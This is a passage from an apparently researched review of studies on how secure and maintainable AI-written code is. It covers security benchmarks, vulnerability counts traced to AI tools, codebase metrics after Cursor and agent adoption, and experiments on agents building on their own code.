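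Two experiments in 2022 compared people coding with and without an AI assistant. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave participants five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. The code from participants with the assistant was significantly less secure, yet they were more often confident in its security. The second result may be more worrying, because people who think their code is safe have little reason to check it.

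In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Participants who wrote C code with an assistant produced about 10% more security bugs than those without one.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Perry's tasks included encrypting a message, where one bad suggestion about the encryption method can make the whole answer insecure. Sandoval's participants wrote functions to manage a shopping list, and the typical flaws were memory errors, which C programmers often make without an assistant. An assistant has less room to make things worse when the unassisted group already makes many mistakes.

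All three studies tested models from 2021 or 2022, so they provide little evidence about the security of code from current models. The finding about confidence depends less on the model, but newer tools may affect people differently.

### Code that works but isn't secure

Newer benchmarks test both whether a program works and whether it resists attack. *BAXBENCH* (2025) asks models to write the server side of 28 web applications in 14 frameworks, 392 tasks in all. The researchers checked that each program worked, then attacked it, for example by sending it fragments of SQL or asking for files outside its own folder. The best model wrote a correct and secure program for 35% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

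When Kadam ran BaxBench again in October 2026, the strongest closed models wrote correct and secure programs for 56% to 59% of tasks, and the leading models with downloadable weights for 40% to 52%. That is a large improvement, but the score depends on how thorough the attacks are. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generated new attacks for the same applications, often trying more variations of each attack, and marked more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers read all 71 new security tests and found only one unsound.

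Agents do worse when they have to add features to large existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 such tasks. In the original study, the agent that completed the most tasks used Claude 4 Sonnet. It wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%, even with a general reminder to consider security.

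One task was to write Django's password check. A secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password. An attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames existed, then target those people. A test of whether the right password works would not reveal this.

*SecureVibeBench* (2025) uses a similar design for C and C++, and again even the best agent produced few solutions that were both correct and secure. In Kadam's October 2026 tests, each frontier model still wrote working but insecure code on 38% to 44% of SusVibes tasks.

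Kadam also found that more capable models write more secure code, with a correlation of 0.97 between scores on programming contests and on BaxBench. Part of this correlation comes from BaxBench counting a program as secure only if it also works, which favors models that write more working programs. But the more capable models also had fewer security warnings per line, which doesn't depend on whether the program works. Capability seems to improve security on average, but newer models aren't always more secure. Zhao and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them had solved, and found that Gemini 3 Pro was less secure than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (21% against 30%).

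Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) is more pessimistic. The company reports an average security pass rate of 56% in July 2026, almost unchanged from 55% in its first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Veracode sells products for finding and fixing security flaws, so it benefits if customers are worried. It tested the models without the tools that coding agents use and without instructions about security.

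Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption methods but only 15% of those on cross-site scripting, where a page lets one visitor's text run as a program in another visitor's browser. They passed 12% of the tasks on log injection, where an attacker inserts false entries into a program's records. The same models would get a much higher average on a test with more SQL tasks and fewer log injection tasks. The 56% average is therefore useful for tracking models over time, provided Veracode keeps the mix of tasks the same, but it is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is secure.

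### The flaws that models miss

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results on types of flaw. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions described what the program should do but never mentioned security. Six frontier agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score.

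The table shows some of the results for all six agents combined:

| Type of flaw | What safe code does | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | Checks limits before reading or writing | 34% |
| Unsafe file paths | Stays inside the intended folder | 24% |
| Injection | Keeps input separate from commands | 24% |
| Access control | Checks who may do what | 18% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuses to fetch forbidden addresses | 2% |
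| Information exposure | Withholds private data | 1% |

The last two rows are based on only seven and eight vulnerabilities, but the general pattern is plausible. A careful programmer checks the length of a list without being told to, and some languages check it automatically, as Rust does on Android. But whether a customer's phone number should appear on a page depends on a policy that may not be anywhere in the code.

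It is debatable whether an agent is to blame for that. An instruction that omits who may see the phone number is as incomplete as the shop manager's request to remove duplicates, and the researchers had prevented the agents from asking questions. Adding a one-sentence request for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%, so some of the failures came from the agents' default behavior rather than a lack of ability.

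Other failures had nothing to do with policy. In one task, Kimi K3 had to write code that imports an archive of files in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, built its own tests, and fixed a problem with damaged archives. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi K3 had used the standard YAML reader, which creates any kind of object the file specifies, so a malicious file could make the program create dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the reader and passed all the tests.

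Some Alibaba staff helped write this benchmark, and Alibaba makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested. Qwen also helped write the tests. Qwen3.8-Max finished in the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism.

### Copying flaws from nearby code

Experts who read 120 of the failed attempts in Wu's study found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. This is good evidence that training on public code passes old flaws on to models.

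Agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked five agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

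The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. When the researchers asked agents to write a new web application next to unrelated ones, insecure code in the unrelated applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by only 3.4 points. The large effect therefore probably applies mainly when an agent has to study the surrounding code to do its job. It also requires similar code to exist, and the researchers found some for 253 of the 804 vulnerabilities they considered.

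Human programmers also copy from nearby code, and the study did not measure how often they copy its flaws. But an agent can add code much faster, so it could spread an old mistake through a project more quickly. Secure nearby code had the opposite effect, raising the share of web applications that were both correct and secure by 4.4 percentage points, so repairing old code may improve what agents write next.

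The agents could often recognize security flaws they had introduced. When asked to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, they identified the flaw 70% of the time.

### Would people have done better?

None of these benchmarks shows that human programmers write safer code. Every SusVibes task is based on a feature that somebody originally wrote with a vulnerability, so the human failure rate is 100% by design. Of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions, 79% were insecure. That lower rate doesn't show that Claude writes safer code than people do, because the benchmark leaves out every feature that people got right the first time. The 79% doesn't describe everyday AI-written code either, because the tasks only cover features where a programmer had already made a security mistake.

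Wu and colleagues chose their tasks in a similar way and preferred the harder ones. SecureVibeBench argues that a fair test should put agents in the exact situations where developers introduced flaws. That is a sensible way to compare agents, but comparing them with people would also require situations where the developers made no mistake.

Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 AI-written files from ordinary projects on GitHub. About 12% of the files contained at least one detectable weakness, and Python had the highest rates of vulnerability, according to *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026). The 12% figure is much lower than the failure rates on the benchmarks, partly because most files do nothing dangerous and partly because static analysis misses many flaws. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, AI-written code had more security alerts than human code in some languages but not in others.

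There is strong evidence that AI-written code often contains vulnerabilities, but only weak evidence that it contains more of them per line than human code. Even if the rates are equal, a team that uses AI to write more code will have more vulnerabilities in total.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab have tried to count the published vulnerabilities that AI-written code caused. Their *Vibe Security Radar* searches the history of the faulty code for traces of AI tools. It had found 78 cases between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. One was in the video program MyTube, in code that Claude Code had helped write. The flaw let a visitor who wasn't logged in become an administrator by registering a passkey, a replacement for a password.

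The monthly number rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Use of coding agents was also growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show that their code was getting worse.

The 78 cases came from 46,831 security advisories, which are public notices about vulnerabilities. That is 0.17%, but it can't be treated as the share of vulnerabilities that AI caused, because only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to tell which lines were at fault. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that the count is a lower bound and that the real number is probably five to ten times higher. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that appears to be largely vibe-coded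 and had more than 300 advisories. The researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20 of them, because most traces of AI were gone.

### Why the number of vulnerabilities doubled

Organizations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The number of reviewed advisories in GitHub's database rose even more steeply. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) counted 10,492 published in 2026 by September 23, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 in each of the previous three years.

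A rise like this can mean that software has more flaws or that people are finding more of them. In an invented example, a country's software contains 20,000 undiscovered flaws, and researchers find 5% of them in a year. The next year, they record twice as many.

| Situation | Undiscovered flaws | Share found | Recorded | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 19,000 |
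| Second year, better detection | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Second year, worse code | 40,000 | 5% | 2,000 | 38,000 |

The official count in the second year is the same whether detection improved or the code got worse. If detection improved, software becomes safer once developers have repaired the flaws, but if the code got worse, twice as many flaws remain as in the year before.

Better detection explains most of the 2026 increase. The security company VulnCheck, whose figures Clubic reported, attributes most of the rise to AI, which can search old code far faster than people can. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and also attributes the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Much of the code in Microsoft's main products is older than any coding model.

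The number of vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code is also far too small to explain the increase. Even if the true number for March was 350, ten times the 35 that Georgia Tech found, organizations recorded an average of about 9,500 vulnerabilities a month in 2026. The number from AI-written code may have grown since March, but it would have to be seven or eight times that 350 to account for most of the increase.

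Some of the flaws are certainly new, including all of those in OpenClaw, which began in late 2025. By September it had 629 advisories in GitHub's database, more than any other project. TensorFlow, Google's much older machine-learning library, was second with 421. OpenClaw's total is high partly because its popularity attracted many people looking for flaws. The project accounts for only about 6% of GitHub's 2026 advisories, so the rise would have been almost as steep without it.

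Researchers could better separate old flaws from new ones by recording when each faulty line was written instead of when the flaw was reported. They could then scan code from different years with the same tool and compare flaws per line. If code from 2026 had more than code from 2019, that would be evidence of a decline, though researchers would still have to allow for flaws already fixed in the older code.

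### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Finding a flaw makes software safer only if someone repairs it and users install the update. Agents already help with repairs. Segal and colleagues found 448 advisories that linked to commits crediting a coding agent. They did not test whether these repairs worked or whether agents had written the original flaws.

Repairs are falling behind in at least one large effort to find security flaws with AI. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in other people's software. A VulnCheck review counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That means only about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share could be higher, because some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have made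 fixes not yet recorded in the ledger. But a volunteer who maintains a small project can't easily deal with dozens of reports at once.

A long list of unrepaired flaws doesn't by itself make software less secure, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them. The danger is that attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws. According to Clubic, the share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit 1,400 of 100,000 vulnerabilities, twice as many as when the total was 50,000.

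## What happens to codebases after AI tools arrive?

Several research groups have followed real projects as AI tools arrived. Most report some kind of decline, but one of the most recent studies found slightly cleaner code. Comparing AI-written and human-written code when it is new can't show how a project changes over a year of taking in AI-written code, because its developers may repair the faults within days or build on them until every change takes longer.

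### GitClear's line counts

GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, publishes some of the most widely quoted figures. It sorts every changed line in a project's history into categories. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, define the ones that matter most here:

- Moved lines are lines that a developer cuts from one place and pastes, unchanged, into another file or function.
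- Copy/pasted lines appear with the same content in more than one file or function within a single commit.
- Churned lines are lines that developers revert, delete or substantially rewrite within two weeks.

Developers usually move lines when they reorganize a project so that several features can share the same code. GitClear therefore treats fewer moved lines and more copied ones as a sign of less reuse. Its first report covered 153 million changed lines from commercial and open-source projects:

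| Year | Moved | Copy/pasted | Churned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 24.8% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 20.5% | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 16.9% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

Harding and Kloster blame AI assistants, which at the time suggested adding new lines but never moving or deleting old ones. The timing only partly supports this explanation. They assume that 5–10% of developers used Copilot in 2022 and 30% in 2023, yet the share of moved lines fell by about 17% in both years. Churn fits their explanation better because it rose much faster in 2023 than in 2022.

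GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the analysis to 211 million lines. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, moved lines fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, and copied lines rose from 8% to 18%. The 2025 figures are probably forecasts, because the report's data ended in 2024 and it included projections for 2025. For the growth in repeated blocks, GitClear's headline was "4x more code cloning", but LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported an eightfold increase during 2024.

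GitClear and another software company, GitKraken, have since analyzed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the results:

| Measure | What GitClear counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Runs of five or more repeated lines | +81% |
| Moved code | Lines that developers move while reorganizing | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
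| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses signs of unexpected input | +47% |

The invoice function that discarded every error is an example of error masking. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that models write such code because working out which inputs can occur takes more effort. He was also encouraged that duplication and churn had recently grown more slowly.

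These changes are large but hard to interpret. GitClear's earlier reports measured moved code as a share of all changed lines. If the 2026 report does the same, the share can fall even if developers move as much code as before. Suppose a team changes 1,000 lines a month and moves 250 of them, or 25%. If AI helps it change 3,000 lines and it still moves 250, the share falls to about 8%.

AI-assisted commits also made up only a quarter of all commits in the data. If they were the same size as the others and contained no moved lines, the overall share of moved lines would fall by 25%, not 70%. For AI-assisted commits alone to cause the whole fall, they would have to be about seven times as large as the others, or GitClear must have failed to recognize many of them. Either is possible. But companies may also have decided to spend less on old code, and GitClear can't rule this out because it has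 no comparison group of similar projects without AI.

On the other hand, the "pre-AI" baseline appears to be 2023, when many developers already used Copilot. The change since 2021 could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need to measure their code, but its findings about AI aren't all negative. Its report *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) compares developers by how much they used AI, based on records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code covering 2,172 developer-weeks in late 2025. Regular users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users on a combined measure of output. They also had 4.1 times as many copied lines and 9.4 times as much churn (87 lines a week against 9). Relative to their output, regular users copied no more than non-users, but they rewrote more than twice as much.

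Most of the gap in output comes from who uses AI and when. Harding points out that regular users are more likely to be senior engineers or to work at startups, and that people turn to AI in their busiest weeks. Regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. The ninefold gap in churn is probably misleading for the same reasons, because someone building a prototype at a startup rewrites a lot of code with or without AI.

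### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing comparison group. It compares 806 GitHub projects whose files showed when they had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but used the same main language and had similar activity over the preceding months.

Their method is called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the average adopting project has 200 static-analysis warnings before Cursor and 312 afterwards, an increase of 56%. Over the same months, the similar projects go from 200 to 240, an increase of 20%. Without Cursor, the adopters would presumably have reached 240 too, so the estimated effect is 312/240 = 1.3, or 30% more warnings. In logarithms, it is the difference between the two changes:

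log(312/200) − log(240/200) = log(1.3)

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new version of the programming language, cancels out. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before adoption.

They followed the projects until August 2025. Averaged over the months after adoption, the effects were:

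| Measure | Effect of adopting Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | No |
| Lines added per month | +29% | Yes |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | Yes |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, a burst that doesn't show in the average. The gain had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

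The result for duplication in He and colleagues' study is much weaker than GitClear's. The study used SonarQube, which usually requires at least ten repeated statements and looks at the whole codebase, while GitClear counts five repeated lines in recent changes. A team could therefore copy many short passages without changing SonarQube's figure much. Even so, the best-controlled evidence doesn't confirm that AI tools cause a large rise in duplication.

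Warnings and complexity are totals for each project, so they normally grow as the project does. In a second analysis, He and colleagues adjusted for each project's size and recent pace. Cursor then had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to a 9% increase. The extra warnings therefore seem to come mainly from having more code. The 9% increase in complexity is the better evidence that the code itself became harder to follow.

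### Does the extra complexity slow projects down?

He and colleagues propose a feedback loop. Cursor helps a team add code quickly, the larger codebase contains more warnings and complexity, and these make later work slower. The second analysis estimates the last step by relating each month's complexity to the number of lines added in the next month:

lines added next month ∝ complexity^(−0.718)

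If complexity doubles while the project's size and other conditions stay the same, the team adds 39% fewer lines (2^(−0.718) = 0.61 times as many). If warnings double, the team likewise adds 33% fewer (2^(−0.588) = 0.67). The paper's text gives much larger reductions, 64.5% and 50.3%, but these don't match the coefficients in its results.

In the same model, using Cursor multiplies the lines added by an estimated 2.84. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to rise to about 4.3 times its original level (4.3^(−0.718) × 2.84 ≈ 1), or warnings to about six times theirs. Complexity actually rose by 42%, which would reduce the lines added by only 22%. The loop may exist, but it is far too weak to explain why a threefold gain vanished within two months.

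He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. Their data give this some support. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, which suggests they were still using the tool, the gain in speed continued. Warnings and complexity also increased more in those months, so the averages for all adopters may understate the effects on teams that keep using Cursor.

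### How solid are the Cursor results?

The greatest weakness is in the paper's appendix, where He and colleagues repeat the estimates with two other versions of difference-in-differences:

| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method | +18% | +26% |
| Method that treats each month's adopters separately | −10% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |

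The older method can be biased when projects adopt a tool at different times, so its agreement with the main one is only mildly reassuring. He and colleagues suggest that the method in the last row may have missed a real effect because some months had few adopters. But its 95% margin of error for complexity runs from about −23% to +20%, which excludes the main estimate of 42%, so small samples alone probably don't explain the disagreement. The methods also differ in how they adjust for things that change after adoption, such as a project's size, and statisticians disagree about when that adjustment helps. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results, but all three methods indicate that Cursor increased the number of lines added.

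The comparison projects may also have used AI tools that left no trace, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used. Of the projects that adopted Cursor, 382 showed signs of another AI tool. The estimated effects were somewhat larger in projects without such signs, as one would expect if earlier tools had already had some effect.

### Adding agents to projects

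In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the main method to coding agents. They dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, which usually came in mid-2025. They separated 401 projects with no sign of an earlier AI tool from 117 that had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

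| Measure | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +8%* | −1%* |

Agents sped up projects only when they were the first visible AI tool, but complexity rose both in those projects and in ones that already used an AI editor. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that teams with an AI editor had already gained most of the available speed, and that agents then added complexity without a matching benefit.

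That is plausible, but the second group provides weak evidence for it. The researchers could match its 117 projects with only 73 others. Its code was also already significantly more complex than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents probably didn't cause all of the increase. The AI editor may have started it, or these projects may have been growing more complex for some other reason.

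The study is also not fully independent support for the Cursor results, because the two papers share three authors and the same main method. If that method overstates the effect on complexity, both papers' estimates will be too high.

### Following individual AI commits

Project totals can't show which lines caused a problem. Liu and colleagues instead scanned the changed files immediately before and after each of about 302,600 commits labeled as AI-written. They counted a warning as introduced by AI if it appeared only after the commit, on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether the warning was still there in the newest version of the project.

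They found that the commits introduced 484,366 issues. Code smells made up 89.3% of these, possible correctness faults 6.0% and possible security faults 4.7%. About 91% of the commits introduced no issues, while the rest averaged 17 or 18 each.

The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was error handling that catches every kind of error, which overlaps with what GitClear calls error masking. Liu and colleagues give an example from ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, where Claude Code wrote a block that silently ignored any failure to load a file. The project's developers fixed it within hours. The coding agent Devin added an undefined variable to Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web data. Any program that ran that part of the code would have failed, and the error took 42 days to fix.

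Of the issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present in the newest version. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers steadily fixed old issues, a smaller share of the older ones should remain. Developers may instead fix or delete most issues soon after they appear and rarely return to the rest, although the older commits also came from different tools and projects.

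The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, but it would rise with the number of AI commits even if their quality were improving. The true survival rate is also uncertain. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 14% of the issues were false alarms, and in about 15% of cases the program was wrong about whether an issue had survived. Issues also counted as resolved if someone deleted or completely rewrote the file containing them.

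Most importantly, the study has no human baseline. Liu and colleagues omitted one because unlabeled commits may also contain AI-written code. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether 22.7% is high. They cite earlier research that found code smells also lasted a long time in human-written software.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and they also added more correctness issues than they removed. Part of this imbalance may come from growth, because a scanner flags more issues in a larger codebase even if each line is no worse than before. Developers still have more possible faults to check, and security and correctness issues matter more than code smells such as unused variables.

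### Fifty long-lived projects

Marchezan and colleagues found the most favorable results. They compared 50 Java and Python projects in 2021, before ChatGPT; in 2024, when developers may have used it; and in 2026, after coding agents had left traces in every project. They divided most of SonarQube's counts by the number of functions so that growth alone would not make a project look worse.

Between 2021 and 2026, code smells per function fell by 7.34% (95% confidence interval 4.03% to 10.54%). SonarQube's estimate of the work needed to fix maintainability problems fell by 11% per function, but a second statistical test did not confirm that result. Complexity, bugs and security warnings did not change significantly.

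This is good evidence that projects don't inevitably deteriorate soon after adopting AI, but much weaker evidence that AI improved these projects. There was no comparison group, and Trautsch and colleagues found that warnings per line had already been falling in Java projects for years before AI. Code smells might therefore have fallen as much or more without it.

Each project also had to have started before 2021, with at least 1,000 commits, at least two core developers and an automated system for building or testing the code. It also had to be available in a public archive in all three years. These conditions excluded any young project that became unmanageable and closed in 2025. The researchers chose them to study established software, so the results may not apply to a new app that one person builds with an agent.

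Old code also dominates the averages. Excluding trivial functions, the researchers counted about a million functions in the 2021 versions and about 90,000 new ones in the 2026 versions. If one function in twelve were new, and the new ones had 50% more code smells than the old, the average would rise by only about 4%. A modest cleanup of old code could completely hide that increase.

Companies' codebases probably change slowly, because a company may still have decades of older code running. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that AI generated only 1.9% of the enterprise code now in use. The estimate may be too low, since AI-written code is hard to recognize, but it doesn't contradict reports that AI writes much of the new code. The company, which assesses software for clients, also rates AI-written code as less maintainable than human-written code, especially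 in large systems.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that follow whole projects or their commits differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Projects | Data up to | Compared with | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Median of 3 contributors, under 2 years old | August 2025 | Similar projects without Cursor | Project totals |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Median age of about 3 years | November 2025 | Similar projects without agents | Project totals |
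| Liu and colleagues | At least 100 GitHub stars | March 2026 | Nothing | Issues from AI commits |
| Marchezan and colleagues | Median of 110 authors, about 11 years old | June 2026 | The same projects in 2021 | Mostly rates per function |

The choice of measure could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions and 400 warnings, or 0.40 per function. After AI tools arrive, it grows to 1,400 functions and 518 warnings, or 0.37 per function. The same project now has 30% more warnings in total, as in the Cursor study, but 7.5% fewer per function, which is almost exactly how much the rate of code smells fell in the long-lived projects.

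Growth can't explain everything, because Cursor still increased complexity by 9% after He and colleagues allowed for size. The type of project may explain the rest. A project with a hundred contributors probably has established conventions, people who reject convoluted code, and old code that gives an agent examples to follow. In a young project with three contributors, one enthusiastic user can write most of the code in a month. He and colleagues found that their results held in the more active projects, but with smaller effects.

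The period matters too, because the Cursor projects mostly used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, while the long-lived projects continued into 2026, when models were considerably better. The newer models may have written cleaner code or removed more old code smells. But most of the code in the 2026 versions was probably written before those models existed, so they had limited influence on the averages.

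Together, these studies make it likely that AI tools increase the amount of code a team has to maintain, and with it the total number of warnings. The evidence that each function gets worse is mixed. It is strongest for complexity, but that evidence comes from one research group and depends on the statistical method.

Static analysis also can't measure how well developers understand their own project. The newsletter Engineering Enablement reported that in a sample of more than 500 companies, maintainability (how easy code is to understand and modify) improved by 3.8% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while developers' confidence that their changes wouldn't break something fell by 6.1%. The two measures had previously moved together. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but an AI tool that explains unfamiliar code could plausibly make the code seem easier to change without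 making developers surer of the result. To find out whether AI-assisted code is harder to change, researchers need to give developers the same task on code written with and without AI.

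## Is AI-written code harder to change later?

Researchers have had people or, more often, coding agents change code that was written with or without AI, and compared the results.

### People as the next developer

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes the first randomized trial of whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change later. The trial had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of the finished programs at random and developed it further without AI.

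The researchers measured how long the second change took, how much of the code the tests covered, and CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls as code smells accumulate. Neither completion time nor code quality differed significantly between the programs written with AI and those written without it. A further analysis suggested that any advantage of the AI-assisted code was small at most and very uncertain. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, so the first developers apparently saved time without leaving extra work for the next ones.

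The trial could still have missed a moderate effect. Its two phases had two groups each, with an average of 38 people per group, and programmers differ greatly in speed. The researchers also treat the first phase as observational. The people who used AI in that phase may have been better or worse programmers than those who didn't, which would affect the code they passed on.

Markus Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score. This is a minor concern, because the company would have more to gain from finding that AI harms maintainability, and completion time doesn't depend on the score. The experiment's age is a bigger limitation. In late 2024, participants used completion and chat tools and put the program together themselves, so the experiment is weak evidence about code that an agent wrote almost alone.

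### Agents building on agents' code

Recruiting hundreds of developers is expensive, so newer studies use an agent as the next developer. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, created a method called CodeThread, which turns an ordinary benchmark task into two changes:

1. The researchers take a project as it was just before its developers fixed a bug or added a feature. They empty some of its functions, leaving only the names and inputs.
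2. An agent writes the missing code from a description.
3. The agent then attempts the bug fix or feature twice, once with the developers' original functions in place and once with its own.

Apart from chance, any difference between the two attempts should come from who wrote the functions. The agent's functions must pass the tests that the original code passed but still fail the tests for the bug fix or feature, because otherwise there would be nothing left to do in step 3.

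Patel and colleagues tested four models, starting with 1,377 tasks from 78 projects in ten languages. Their main comparison covers the 406 tasks that remained for all four. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on its own functions instead of the developers'. The paper gives only the last task count, but the others can be calculated from its percentages.

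| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The FeatBench figures mean very little, since Claude's gain is one task and GPT-5's loss is two. Over all 406 tasks, Claude and MiniMax each solved 25 fewer on their own code and GLM solved 39 fewer, while GPT-5 solved the same number. The average drop was 5.5 percentage points. It was larger for refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does (8.2 points), than for bug fixes (4.1 points).

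Each agent had only one attempt per task and version, so some of these differences are due to luck. In the full results, agents succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. They succeeded on the human code in 292 of these and on the agent code in 162. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such an uneven split, but the agent code was still the better starting point in more than a third of these cases.

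### What made the agent code worse?

Patel and colleagues found that neither the complexity nor the length of the agent's functions predicted which version would succeed in these cases. A change in how the functions checked their inputs or handled errors was a much better predictor, and it multiplied the odds in favor of the human version by 1.83. If the human version would otherwise have succeeded in 60% of these cases, such a change would raise that to 73%.

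In one project, for example, the agent gave an option on a web page a "disabled" setting that the developers' version didn't have. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. When the agent added another option in the follow-up task, it gave that one the same setting, and all nine tests failed.

The agent's functions had passed the old tests, so these differences are best understood as faults or design choices that no test covered. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version succeeded and the agent's functions differed from the developers'. It attributed 20.6% of the failures to those differences and classified 74.4% as unrelated. Language models also labeled the types of difference, but a human check confirmed 48 of 50 labels on the point that mattered for the analysis.

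### Three changes in a row

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested agents on sequences of three successive code changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 of these sequences from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent worked once from the developers' earlier code and once from its own. The instructions and tests were the same both times, and the agent never saw the tests.

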